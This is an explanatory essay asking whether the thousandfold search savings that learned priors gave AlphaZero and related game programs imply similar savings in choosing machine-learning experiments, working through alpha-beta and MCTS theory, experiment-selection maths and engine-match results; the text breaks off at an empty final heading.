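# What learned evaluation in game-playing AI shows about saving machine-learning experiments

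## Game search, learned evaluation and the claim about research

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while its opponent, the conventional engine Stockfish, examined about 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40 thousand a second and the engine Elmo examined 35 million. Each program had one minute per move and AlphaZero won both matches, so it chose stronger moves while examining roughly 875 times fewer positions. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which summarised a fuller evaluation a year later, put the chess figures at 60 thousand and 60 million,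 a thousandfold difference. It also reported that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a standard engine tens of millions.

AlphaZero needed so little search because a trained neural network directed its search. Research in machine learning (ML) also proceeds largely by trying things out, and each trial uses computing power. If researchers, or AI systems doing research, could judge much better which experiments to run, perhaps they could reach the same insights with a small fraction of the experiments. Is the result from games evidence for this, and if so, for how large a saving?

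### How a program searches a game

A game tree has a branch for every legal move from a position, then a branch for every reply to each of those moves, and so on. One turn by one side is a ply, and the number of moves available at each turn is the branching factor. A tree with branching factor $w$ and a depth of $d$ plies ends in $w^d$ final positions, or leaves. Go's tree is far too large to search in full. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the roboticist Eric Jang, who spent a sabbatical rebuilding DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo, puts the figures at about 361 possible moves at the start and up to 300 moves in a game, which gives something like $361^{300}$ lines of play.

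Programs therefore stop searching early and use an evaluation function to score the positions reached. Plaat's textbook on games and reinforcement learning, *Learning to Play* (2020), traces this pairing of search and evaluation back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. When AlphaZero appeared, Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function that multiplied features of the position, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, by tuned weights and added up the results.

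A tree of three moves and two plies is enough to show how the search works. The player to move can choose A, B or C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these scores (higher is better for the first player):

| Move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| B | 2, 8, 9 | 2 |
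| C | 1, 4, 7 | 1 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the first player, so each move is worth its lowest score, and A is best. Brute force takes nine evaluations to find this, while alpha-beta search takes five. After finding that A is worth 3, alpha-beta evaluates the first reply to B, which scores 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less, so B cannot beat A, and the search skips the other two replies, which score 8 and 9. It rules out C in the same way after one reply. Skipping these positions cannot change the choice, because A would be best whatever they scored.

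TheTOTAL saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. A program that starts with C, then tries B and then A, finds each move better than the one before, so it can skip nothing and evaluates all nine positions. Plaat shows that in the best case alpha-beta needs $w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$ leaves, which is roughly the square root of the number in the full tree. With ten moves per turn and six plies, that means about two thousand leaves instead of a million (Plaat rounds it to one thousand). Alternatively, the program can search about twice as deep for the same effort. In the worst case, alpha-beta saves nothing. Engine programmers have therefore put a lot of work into guessing the best move first, and Plaat reports that strong programs do so at more than 90 per cent of positions.

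Stockfish examines 70 million positions a second while pruning heavily and choosing fairly well which moves to try first. AlphaZero's advantage is therefore over a selective search rather than a blind one.

### What the network adds

AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a handwritten rule. The network takes the position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy prior, which gives each available move a probability before any search. The number $v$ is the value, an estimate of the expected result from this position, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. (The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) notes that writers on games usually keep "evaluation function" for a fixed rule and "value function" for a learned one, though a program can use both in the same way.) Jang explains that the policy prior reduces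 the breadth of the tree, since most moves are not worth examining, and the value reduces its depth, since a program that evaluates positions well need not play the game out. Strong human players limit both when they consider only a few candidate moves and resign dozens of moves before the end.

The search that uses these estimates is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It grows the tree one step at a time. Each step, or simulation, walks down from the current position, adds a new position at the bottom, asks the network for its value, and then updates the averages of all the moves on the way back up. On the way down it picks, at each position, the move $a$ with the highest

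$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found below that move so far, $P(a)$ is its prior probability, $N(a)$ counts the visits to it, $N$ counts the visits to the position as a whole, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Set $c$ to 1, let the values found below A average 0.2, and count the network's evaluation of the starting position as that position's first visit. The first five simulations all go to A. By then A's bonus has shrunk enough that the sixth goes to B, while C is still unvisited. If the values found below B are high, its average rises and it gets more simulations. Otherwise the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the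 move with the most visits.

Alpha-beta skips a branch only after proving that it cannot affect the result, whereas MCTS neglects a branch because the network gives it a low rating, which may be wrong. The exploration term reduces this risk but uses up simulations. With a poor prior, MCTS may therefore play a worse move. In the nine-leaf tree, a bad order made alpha-beta do extra evaluations, but it still found the right answer.

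AlphaZero learns its prior from self-play. After each game, training moves $v$ towards the result and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's distribution of visits, and the improved network then guides the search in later games. This kind of loop, in which search improves on a network's choices and the network learns to imitate the search, is called expert iteration. A count of positions per move does not include the computation used for that training.

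### Experiments as the thing to be searched

An experiment here means one training or evaluation run to test whether a machine-learning idea works. For example, a researcher may suspect that a different mix of training data would help. She trains one small model on the new mix and another on the old one, then compares their errors on text that neither has seen. If the new mix helps, she may repeat the comparison with larger models, because some improvements disappear as models get larger.

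Runs like these account for a good deal of AI companies' spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs for released models took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. For OpenAI in 2024, that was about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research and development compute. The rest covers experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data and unreleased models, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of experiments. Budgets have grown a great deal since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

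A bigger budget does not remove the limit, since the experiments grow too. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's case that ML is an empirical field, that nobody can work out by reasoning alone what will succeed, and that past a certain point extra researchers just wait for the same machines. How much this limits research depends on whether small experiments are enough. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four AI firms to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. It found that the two were good substitutes in its baseline model, but hardly substitutes at all once the model allowed for the growing amount of compute that near-frontier experiments need. Davidson doubts that frontier-sized experiments are the real constraint. Training runs have grown faster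 than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone can run has fallen over the past decade, yet he sees no matching slowdown in algorithmic progress.

Either way, someone has to choose. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, write the choice down as an optimisation problem. There is a space of ideas $x$, each with a cost $c(x)$ to implement and test and a score $f(x)$ that only the test reveals. With a total budget $N$, the task is to pick ideas $x_1, \dots, x_n$ so as to

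$$\text{maximise } \max_i f(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c(x_i) \le N.$$

On this view, proposing ideas takes few resources and testing them takes nearly all of them. The system, AIM, uses a language model to group the proposals into research directions and rank them before any experiments run. It uses a ranking rather than predicted scores because choosing what to run requires only an order. The ranking plays the same role as move ordering in alpha-beta search.

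Other automated research systems resemble game programs even more closely. The one in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) arranges its experiments in a tree. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising result to build on and abandons the other branches. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that tests ideas in batches of 50 or 80. At first, half of the ideas combine earlier successes and half are deliberately new, and the share of new ones shrinks as the search goes on. The MCTS formula makes the same trade-off between building on good results and exploring new options, but it uses visit counts instead of a schedule. None of these systems can prove that a branch is safe to skip, as alpha-beta does, because a disappointing run seldom shows that another run is not worth making.

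Human researchers also have to choose what to try next, but they keep fewer records. Jang drew his own experiments on the Go project as a tree of successes, failures and mixed results, with occasional jumps to a new branch when an old one was no longer productive. The language models he used, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could carry out almost any experiment he described, but they were much worse at choosing the next one or noticing when a line of work no longer made sense. He expected that newer models might change this.

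### The inference, step by step

The argument from games to research goes like this:

1. In board games, learned priors cut the number of positions that a program must examine to find a strong move, by a factor of about a thousand.
2. Choosing which ML experiments to run is also a search, with many candidates, a costly test and a limited budget.
3. People or models can learn a useful prior over experiments, one that picks out the better proposals before anyone runs them.
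4. So the number of experiments per insight could fall by a similar factor.

Matches between engines show that learned priors reduce the number of positions a program needs to search. Finding out whether they also reduce total computation requires counting all the compute used, including training. Controlled experiments are needed to separate the network's contribution from other differences between two programs. Whether choosing experiments is the same sort of search depends on how much compute a run takes, how noisy its result is, and whether results on small models carry over to large ones, all of which can be measured. Tests in which a predictor forecasts experimental results can show that a useful prior exists. Trials in which the predictor chooses which experiments to run are better evidence because they measure the saving directly.

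Steps 1 to 3 don't establish the size of the saving, so the words "a similar factor" need separate support. In the nine-leaf tree, even a perfect prior could save at most a factor of nine. A research system that tests ideas in batches of 80 could save at most a factor of 80 per batch, by testing only the best idea. Larger factors need either a much larger pool of proposals or a long chain of choices in which the savings multiply. The theory of game search covers in some detail when this happens.

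"Insight" is also a vague term. The essay *You can't skip exploration* splits research output into throughput (how many experiments a researcher runs), modelling efficiency (how much the researcher learns from each) and exploration quality (how well the researcher chooses them). Experiments per insight can fall when either of the last two improves. The analogy with AlphaZero is about choosing experiments, so it doesn't cover a researcher who learns more from the same ones.

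### Three sizes of claim

Discussions of this analogy tend to run together three claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

**Some saving** means that good selection reduces the number of experiments needed by a worthwhile amount, such as a half or a factor of ten. A predictor only has to do reliably better than chance and use much less compute than the runs it replaces.

A thousandfold saving would mean that one well-chosen experiment is as useful as about a thousand chosen at random or, in a closer parallel to Stockfish, a thousand chosen by today's competent researchers. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, $4.5 billion did not go into final runs. If all of it had paid for experiments, the modest claim of a twofold saving would have reduced it to $2.25 billion, and a thousandfold saving to $4.5 million. A predictor that beats chance is not evidence for a thousandfold saving, because the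 predictor would have to find the very best proposals among a great many, which is harder than telling good from bad on average.

The saving could keep growing if better selection of experiments led to better research, which produced better predictors, which selected better still, much as AlphaZero's network and search improve each other. But even a thousandfold saving could happen only once. The sceptic in Davidson's essay grants that researchers might eventually optimise their experiments fully, but argues that progress would still slow down, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last. A one-off saving, however large, only delays that slowdown. To avoid it, selection would have to improve at least as fast as the remaining ideas become harder to find, and a match between two finished chess programs cannot show whether it would.

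## Theory: how much a good prior can shorten a search

In the nine-leaf tree, trying the best move first cut the number of evaluations from nine to five. The saving grows quickly as the tree gets deeper. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, proved the best-case count given earlier, which is $w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$ of the $w^d$ leaves.

To prove that a position is worth, say, 3, a program must show that the first player can get at least 3 and that the opponent can prevent anything better. The first proof needs one good move at each of the first player's turns and every possible reply by the opponent, which makes $w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ leaves. The second needs one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and every possible move by the first player, which makes $w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ leaves. Both proofs include the line in which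 both sides play their best moves, so adding the two counts includes its leaf twice, and one must be subtracted. In the nine-leaf tree, the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

With 35 moves per position, roughly the average in chess, the formula gives:

| Plies | Full tree | Best move always first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | none |
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 times |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 times |
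| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 750,000 times |

Move ordering shortens a search only when the search is at least two plies deep. At one ply, even perfect ordering saves nothing, because the program must evaluate every alternative to prove that a move is best.

Engines had most of this saving long before AlphaZero, because they so often searched the best move first. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) cited four chess programs whose trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the size of the minimal tree. (The true minimum is smaller than this minimal tree, because choosing a different refuting move sometimes gives a smaller tree, but nobody could compute the true minimum exactly.) These programs ordered their moves using handwritten rules and the results of shallower searches.

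So better ordering inside alpha-beta can hardly explain a thousandfold advantage over an engine like Stockfish. The advantage has to come from skipping moves without proving that they don't matter, and from evaluating positions well enough to need fewer of them. Stockfish skips moves too, and Silver and colleagues list several of its shortcuts, such as searching moves late in the order less deeply. But skipping moves is risky when the rules for choosing which to skip are poor. Plaat recounts that early programs examined only the moves that simple rules marked as sensible, and missed too many tactical points. Chess and checkers programmers went back to considering every move as soon as they had the computing power.

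### How the prior directs AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, adds an exploration bonus of $c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}/(1+N(a))$ to each move's average value. A move with twice the prior gets twice the bonus for the same number of visits. *A0C* (2018) points out that the 1 in the denominator lets the prior affect which move is chosen even before a move's first visit.

The older UCT rule has no prior. Its bonus is $c\sqrt{\log N / N(a)}$, which is infinite for an unvisited move, so the program has to try every move once before it can concentrate on any. In a chess position with 35 moves, this takes 35 simulations, and the same happens at every later position that the search explores beyond a first try of each move. PUCT can use its prior to ignore most of those moves from the start.

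Suppose now that the network in the earlier example is wrong and C is the best move. The prior probabilities are still 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, and $c$ is still 1. Visits below A return a value of 0.2, visits below B return −0.2, and visits below C return 0.6. Unvisited moves start with an average of 0. The first five simulations go to A and the sixth to B, as before. B's value is negative, so the next nine go to A. By the sixteenth, C's bonus has risen to 0.4 while A's total has fallen to 0.39, so C gets its first visit. That visit returns 0.6, and every simulation through the thirtieth then goes to C. After 30 simulations, C has 15 visits, A has 14 and B has 1, and the program would play C. After 100, the counts are 82 for C, 16 for A and 2 for B.

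Here the search took about 30 simulations to overcome the prior, but with a worse prior it takes much longer. If the network gives C a probability of 0.01 and A still has 0.7, C gets its first visit only after more than 500 simulations. At 0.001 it takes about 41,000. C's bonus must slightly exceed A's average of 0.2, and since the bonus grows with the square root of the total visits, this takes roughly $(0.2/P)^2$ simulations. Making the prior ten times lower therefore delays C's first visit about a hundredfold. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training, so it would normally never have tried C with a prior of 0.001.

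Programmers guard against this in a few ways. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the starting position, so that moves with tiny probabilities sometimes get a visit. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of the game, uses a version of the rule that raises $c$ slowly as visits accumulate. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* gives $c$ as $1.25 + \log\frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$, which hardly changes over the first thousand visits but would shorten a wait of tens of thousands of visits. The prior's influence also fades during the search itself. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visits approximate a compromise between the values found and the prior, and that the weight on the prior eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times more search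 reduces that weight to a tenth.

### Why depth produces the large factors

PUCT comes with no simple formula for how much search a better prior saves. A related method does. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, studied puzzles with one player and no chance, where the program has to find a sequence of moves that reaches a goal and recognises the goal only on arrival. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always extends the sequence with the lowest $d/\pi$. Here $d$ is the length of the sequence and $\pi$ is the probability that the prior gives to the whole of it, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. They proved that the number of expansions before the program finds a solution is at most

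$$\frac{d}{\pi}$$

for the solution with the lowest such ratio.

To prove this, let $C$ be that ratio. Every sequence the program has followed by then has a ratio of at most $C$, so a sequence of length $\ell$ has a probability of at least $\ell/C$. The probabilities of these separate sequences add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most $C$, and the program has expanded at most $C$ positions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound for the same search, so a low probability for the solution makes the search slow.

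For a ten-step solution, if the prior gives each correct step a probability of 0.5, then $\pi = 0.5^{10}$ and the bound is 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 expansions. If it gives each correct step 0.9, then $\pi$ is about 0.35 and the bound is about 29, an improvement by a factor of 357. For a one-step solution, the same better prior lowers the bound from 2 to about 1.1, a factor of 1.8. The ten-step factor is $1.8^{10}$ because the improvement multiplies at each step.

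This helps explain how a modest improvement in judgement could produce the thousandfold figure from chess. If two programs both search twenty plies deep, one can examine a thousandth as many positions as the other by considering about 29 per cent fewer moves at each ply, because the reductions multiply. This is only a rough guide, since real engines search some lines much deeper than others.

Orseau and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It solved 88 levels with a uniform prior and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level. With a trained network as the prior, it solved all 1,000 using 6.6 million expansions in total, and the solutions averaged about 40 steps. The easiest 950 levels needed about 168 expansions each, but two levels took about 3.9 million of the 6.6 million, presumably because the network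 gave some necessary step a very low probability. Mixing 1 per cent of random choice into the prior cut the total to 5.0 million.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. LAMA, a general-purpose planner with handwritten heuristics and no training on Sokoban, solved all 1,000 levels with 3.2 million expansions. This was fewer than the trained network needed, although the network did better on most levels. These totals also exclude the 3.5 billion steps used to train the network.

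The program can limit the harm from a bad trained prior by giving half of its probability to that prior and half to a uniform one. It follows from the bound that the program then never needs more than twice the bound of whichever prior is better for that puzzle. A laboratory could do something similar by reserving part of its budget for experiments that its predictor ranks low.

The bound implies the largest saving when only one sequence works. If many sequences lead to a goal, a program can sample from the prior until one succeeds, and the number of attempts it needs depends on the combined probability of all the successful sequences. In a puzzle where half of all sequences of a given length succeed, random choice needs about two attempts, so even a perfect prior could save only a factor of two. Similarly, good selection saves less when researchers could reach an insight by many different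 routes.

### What feedback does to the calculation

The ten-step search takes many attempts because the program gets no signal about whether its first step was right until it has finished the tenth. If it gets a reliable signal after step five, the problem splits into two five-step searches, and the attempts needed for each add instead of multiplying. With a signal after every step, it splits into ten one-step searches.

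| Reliable signal after | Bound at 0.5 per step | Bound at 0.9 per step | Gain from the better prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 10 steps | 10,240 | 29 | 357 times |
| every 5 steps | 320 | 17 | 19 times |
| every step | 20 | 11 | 1.8 times |

With the weaker prior, feedback alone shortens the search from 10,240 steps to 20, which leaves little for the better prior to save. The two are largely substitutes, so a search that already gets feedback at every step can't also get the 357-fold saving from the better prior.

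*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) analyses search guided by signals that are not fully reliable. In its opening example, the solution is one of the $2^{100}$ leaves of a tree 100 steps deep with two choices at each step. The tree has 1,000 marked positions halfway down, one of which leads to the solution. A program that first finds the marked positions and then searches below each one needs at most about $1001 \times 2^{51}$ visits, hundreds of billions of times fewer than $2^{100}$, even though 999 of the signals are false. The paper's algorithm restarts the search from promising positions. In the best case, $q$ restarting points reduce a search of $T$ visits to roughly $q\,T^{1/q}$. The gain disappears when misleading signals are everywhere.

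False signals can make a search take much longer. According to the same paper, methods like AlphaZero's spend most of their effort searching below the first position that looks good. If that position is misleading, the time needed to recover can grow doubly exponentially with the depth of the solution. In a game, the intermediate signal comes from the value network, which AlphaZero can check against the final results of millions of games. Research also has intermediate signals, but fewer ways to check them.

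### Choosing one experiment from many

In the case with no depth, a researcher has $M$ proposals and can run only one. A predictor first scores them all, using negligible compute, and she runs the one with the highest score. How many randomly chosen experiments would she need to run for the best of them to be as good as the predictor's pick?

Measure each proposal's outcome $Y$ in standard deviations from the average proposal, and scale the predictor's score $X$ in the same way. Assume that both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution jointly, with correlation $r$. Then

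$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything about the outcome that the predictor misses. It averages zero and is independent of $X$. Write $m_M$ for the expected maximum of $M$ independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The top-scoring proposal has an expected score of $m_M$, so its expected outcome is $r\,m_M$. The proposal that is really the best has an expected outcome of $m_M$. The predictor's choice therefore gets a fraction $r$ of the best available gain, whatever the size of the pool. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, state the same result as $\sqrt{R^2}$, and the best of the five language models they tested had an $R^2$ of 0.49, or an $r$ of 0.7.

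Seventy per cent of the best gain sounds close to perfect, but in experiments it is worth much less. With $M = 100$, the expected maximum is 2.51 standard deviations, so the predictor's choice averages 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76. The best of 16 random draws also averages about 1.76. One selected run is therefore worth about 16 random ones, whereas a perfect predictor would make it worth 100. In general, the number of equivalent runs $k$ solves

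$$m_k = r\,m_M.$$

For large $M$, the expected maximum is close to $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Putting this into the equation gives $\ln k \approx r^2 \ln M$, or

$$k \approx M^{r^2}.$$

The approximation gets the shape right but is too low for pools of realistic size (it gives about 10 instead of 16 for the case above). Solving the equation with more exact values of $m_M$ gives these equivalent runs:

| Proposals | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
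|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 53 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 170 | 2,200 |

At $r = 0.7$, having a hundred times as many proposals makes the selected run worth only about eleven times as much. For one run to be worth a thousand random ones at that $r$, the predictor would need a pool of about 320,000 proposals, as good on average as the first hundred and different enough to count as separate draws. At $r = 0.9$, a few thousand would be enough. Better prediction therefore helps more than additional proposals, and a thousandfold saving in a single step needs a predictor that is nearly always right about a very large pool.

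These figures also compare the predictor with random choice, but competent researchers already choose better than that. Suppose a researcher's own judgement has an $r$ of 0.5 and a model offers 0.7. With 100 proposals, the researcher's top choice is on average as good as the best of 6 random runs, and the model's is as good as the best of 16, which is less than three times as many. The calculation also treats the outcome of a run as known once it finishes, although confirming a noisy result takes further runs.

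The saving factor stays the same when the choice is repeated. Suppose the researcher goes through twenty rounds, each with 100 new proposals that build on the last result. She needs 20 runs with the predictor and about 320 to do equally well without it. The ratio is still 16 because she learns the outcome of each round before starting the next. This is the same case as the last row of the feedback table, but the factor per step is larger because each step has 100 options instead of a few.

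### When a few results are worth most

The Gaussian assumption rules out an experiment worth a hundred ordinary ones, and many researchers would say those are the experiments that matter. Suppose instead that gains multiply, so that each standard deviation makes a proposal $e$ (about 2.7) times as valuable. The best of 100 proposals is then typically worth $e^{2.51}$, or 12.3, times as much as the median proposal, and the predictor's choice is worth $e^{1.76}$, or 5.8, times as much. (These are geometric means. Ordinary averages would give more weight to lucky draws.) The gain from the predictor's choice is now less than half of the best gain, instead of 70 per cent. If each standard deviation multiplies the value by 7.4, it falls to about 22 per cent.

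By this measure, one selected run is still equivalent to 16 random ones, because stretching the scale doesn't change the ranking of the proposals. It does change how much worse the result is when the search misses the best proposal.

The formula fails in a more extreme case, where one of 1,000 proposals is a breakthrough and the other 999 are worth almost nothing by comparison. If the predictor ranks the breakthrough first half the time, one selected run has the same chance of finding it as 500 random runs. If the predictor ranks the other 999 well but is no better than chance at spotting the breakthrough, one selected run is worth only one random run. Measuring the correlation on ordinary proposals wouldn't show which kind of predictor we have. Either kind seems possible, because breakthroughs might stand out by their large effects, or they might be results that nobody's experience would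 have led them to expect. With heavy tails, the saving could therefore be far larger or far smaller than the table gives, depending on how well the predictor spots breakthroughs, which is hard to measure because they are rare.

### Which case research resembles

Most machine-learning experiments return a result when they finish. The researcher who changed the mix of training data in the earlier example gets an error figure from her first small run. A partial improvement usually still lowers the error, though by less, so she can learn something before the whole plan is right. Automated systems that build trees of experiments also score each branch before extending it. In these respects research resembles a series of one-step choices, so the factors in the equivalent-runs table apply rather than those for ten-step plans.

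Some research does require a chain of correct choices, though. A new architecture may perform worse than the old one until its learning rate, initialisation and normalisation all suit it. Suppose each has ten options and only one combination works. Trying combinations at random takes 1,000 attempts on average. A researcher who picks the right option for each setting with probability 0.5 needs 8 on average, 125 times fewer. If she could test each setting separately, random search would take 30 attempts and she would take 6, so her judgement would save a factor of 5. Such chains would make research taste much more valuable than any single-step test of prediction suggests.

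Scale can also create a chain of decisions. If a method's advantage appears only in large models, small runs give no signal, or a false one like most of the marked positions in the 100-step tree. The researcher then has to commit to several decisions before an expensive run shows whether they were right. How often small runs mislead is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines how much depth research has.

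A thousandfold saving from chains alone would take about twelve consecutive choices without feedback if better judgement improved the odds by 1.8 times at each, or five choices if it improved them fivefold. Few projects today have that many choices in a row without feedback, which may partly be because researchers avoid them. Nobody would start a ten-step plan that was likely to take 10,240 runs, so researchers pick problems that they can break into pieces with a result after each. If better judgement brought the same plan down to 29 runs, they might attempt it. The saving would then come from projects that used to be impractical, and a count of experiments on today's kind of project would not include it.

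## Engine matches: fewer positions, stronger play

In theory, a good prior can shorten a deep search enormously. Matches between engines give an idea of how much learned networks shortened it in practice. The results need some interpretation, because two engines usually differ in several ways at once.

### AlphaGo and the comparison with Deep Blue

DeepMind first claimed a saving of this kind for AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described separate networks for the policy prior and the value, which AlphaZero later combined into one.

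The policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly on positions held back from training, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. Small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength, as one would expect if the benefit of better predictions compounds over a deep search.

The value network was harder to train. Trained on the same human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a single result, so 30 million of them contain far fewer than 30 million independent examples. The team then trained the network on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game, and the error on new positions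 fell to 0.23.

The team also improved the policy network through self-play, and the improved version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Yet AlphaGo played better with the original network as its prior. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas the improved network had learned to pick the single best one. A prior for search has to include the good candidates, even if it is sometimes wrong about which is best. Similarly, a model trained to name the best proposal could be a poor guide to choosing the next twenty experiments.

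In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. A single-machine version had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional of the top rank, four games to one. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples* gives 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs for the match with Lee.

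The 2016 paper says that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against world champion Garry Kasparov. It credits the policy network with choosing the positions more intelligently and the value network with judging them more precisely.

This comparison is weak evidence for a saving, because the two programs played different games. Alpha-beta search, which Deep Blue used, had never worked well in Go, so Deep Blue's method would not have matched AlphaGo at any number of positions. The count also depends on which positions are included. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout, in which a much simpler policy played both sides to the end of the game. Counting every position in those playouts would make the total far higher.

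### The first match with Stockfish

AlphaZero and Stockfish at least played the same game. In the 100 games of 2017, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, and 25 of its wins came with the white pieces. Its score was therefore 64 to 36. On the Elo scale, which chess organisers use to rate playing strength, a lead of $\Delta$ points means an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

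with a draw counting as half. A score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

Many people in computer chess thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, sent a comment to Chess.com, which Pineta reposted on the chess server Lichess in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Romstad objected to the fixed minute per move because the programmers had put a lot of effort into making Stockfish identify critical moments and spend extra time on them. He also pointed out that the version was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had tested properly.

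Critics also complained that Stockfish had only a 1-gigabyte hash table for its 64 threads. An engine uses this table to store positions it has already searched, so that it can reuse the results when a different order of moves leads to the same position. An opening book, which supplies prepared moves for the start of the game, might also have helped Stockfish. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, which some critics described as a supercomputer.

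### The larger match of 2018

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The match conditions addressed most of these objections. The Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* adds details of Stockfish's memory and its tablebases, which contain perfect play for endings with few pieces.

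| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | not stated | yes |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80 thousand | 60 thousand |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

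The opponent was still Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess engines. AlphaZero also beat the newest development version of Stockfish, as of January 2018, and a variant with a strong opening book, both by a large margin. It won again when games started from common human openings and from the 2016 TCEC openings, though it lost more games from the TCEC openings, many of which favour one side.

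Under the better conditions, AlphaZero's lead shrank to about 52 Elo points (a score of 574.5 out of 1,000), roughly half its lead in the first match. ChessBase reported 104 points and called the result roughly the same, but the published score does not support that figure. Some of the critics' complaints were therefore probably justified, although AlphaZero still won. Both matches had many draws, which compress Elo differences.

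The 2018 paper could not settle whether the two programs had comparable hardware. Stockfish cannot use TPUs or graphics processors, and AlphaZero's network would be very slow on ordinary processors, so the team ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. The team estimated that one of these TPUs is about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a card ChessBase compared with one that cost $1,200. Four such cards are not a supercomputer, but there is no obvious way to compare them with 44 processor cores. Counting positions avoids this problem, but it treats one pass through a large network as equal to one quick handwritten evaluation.

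### Playing with less time

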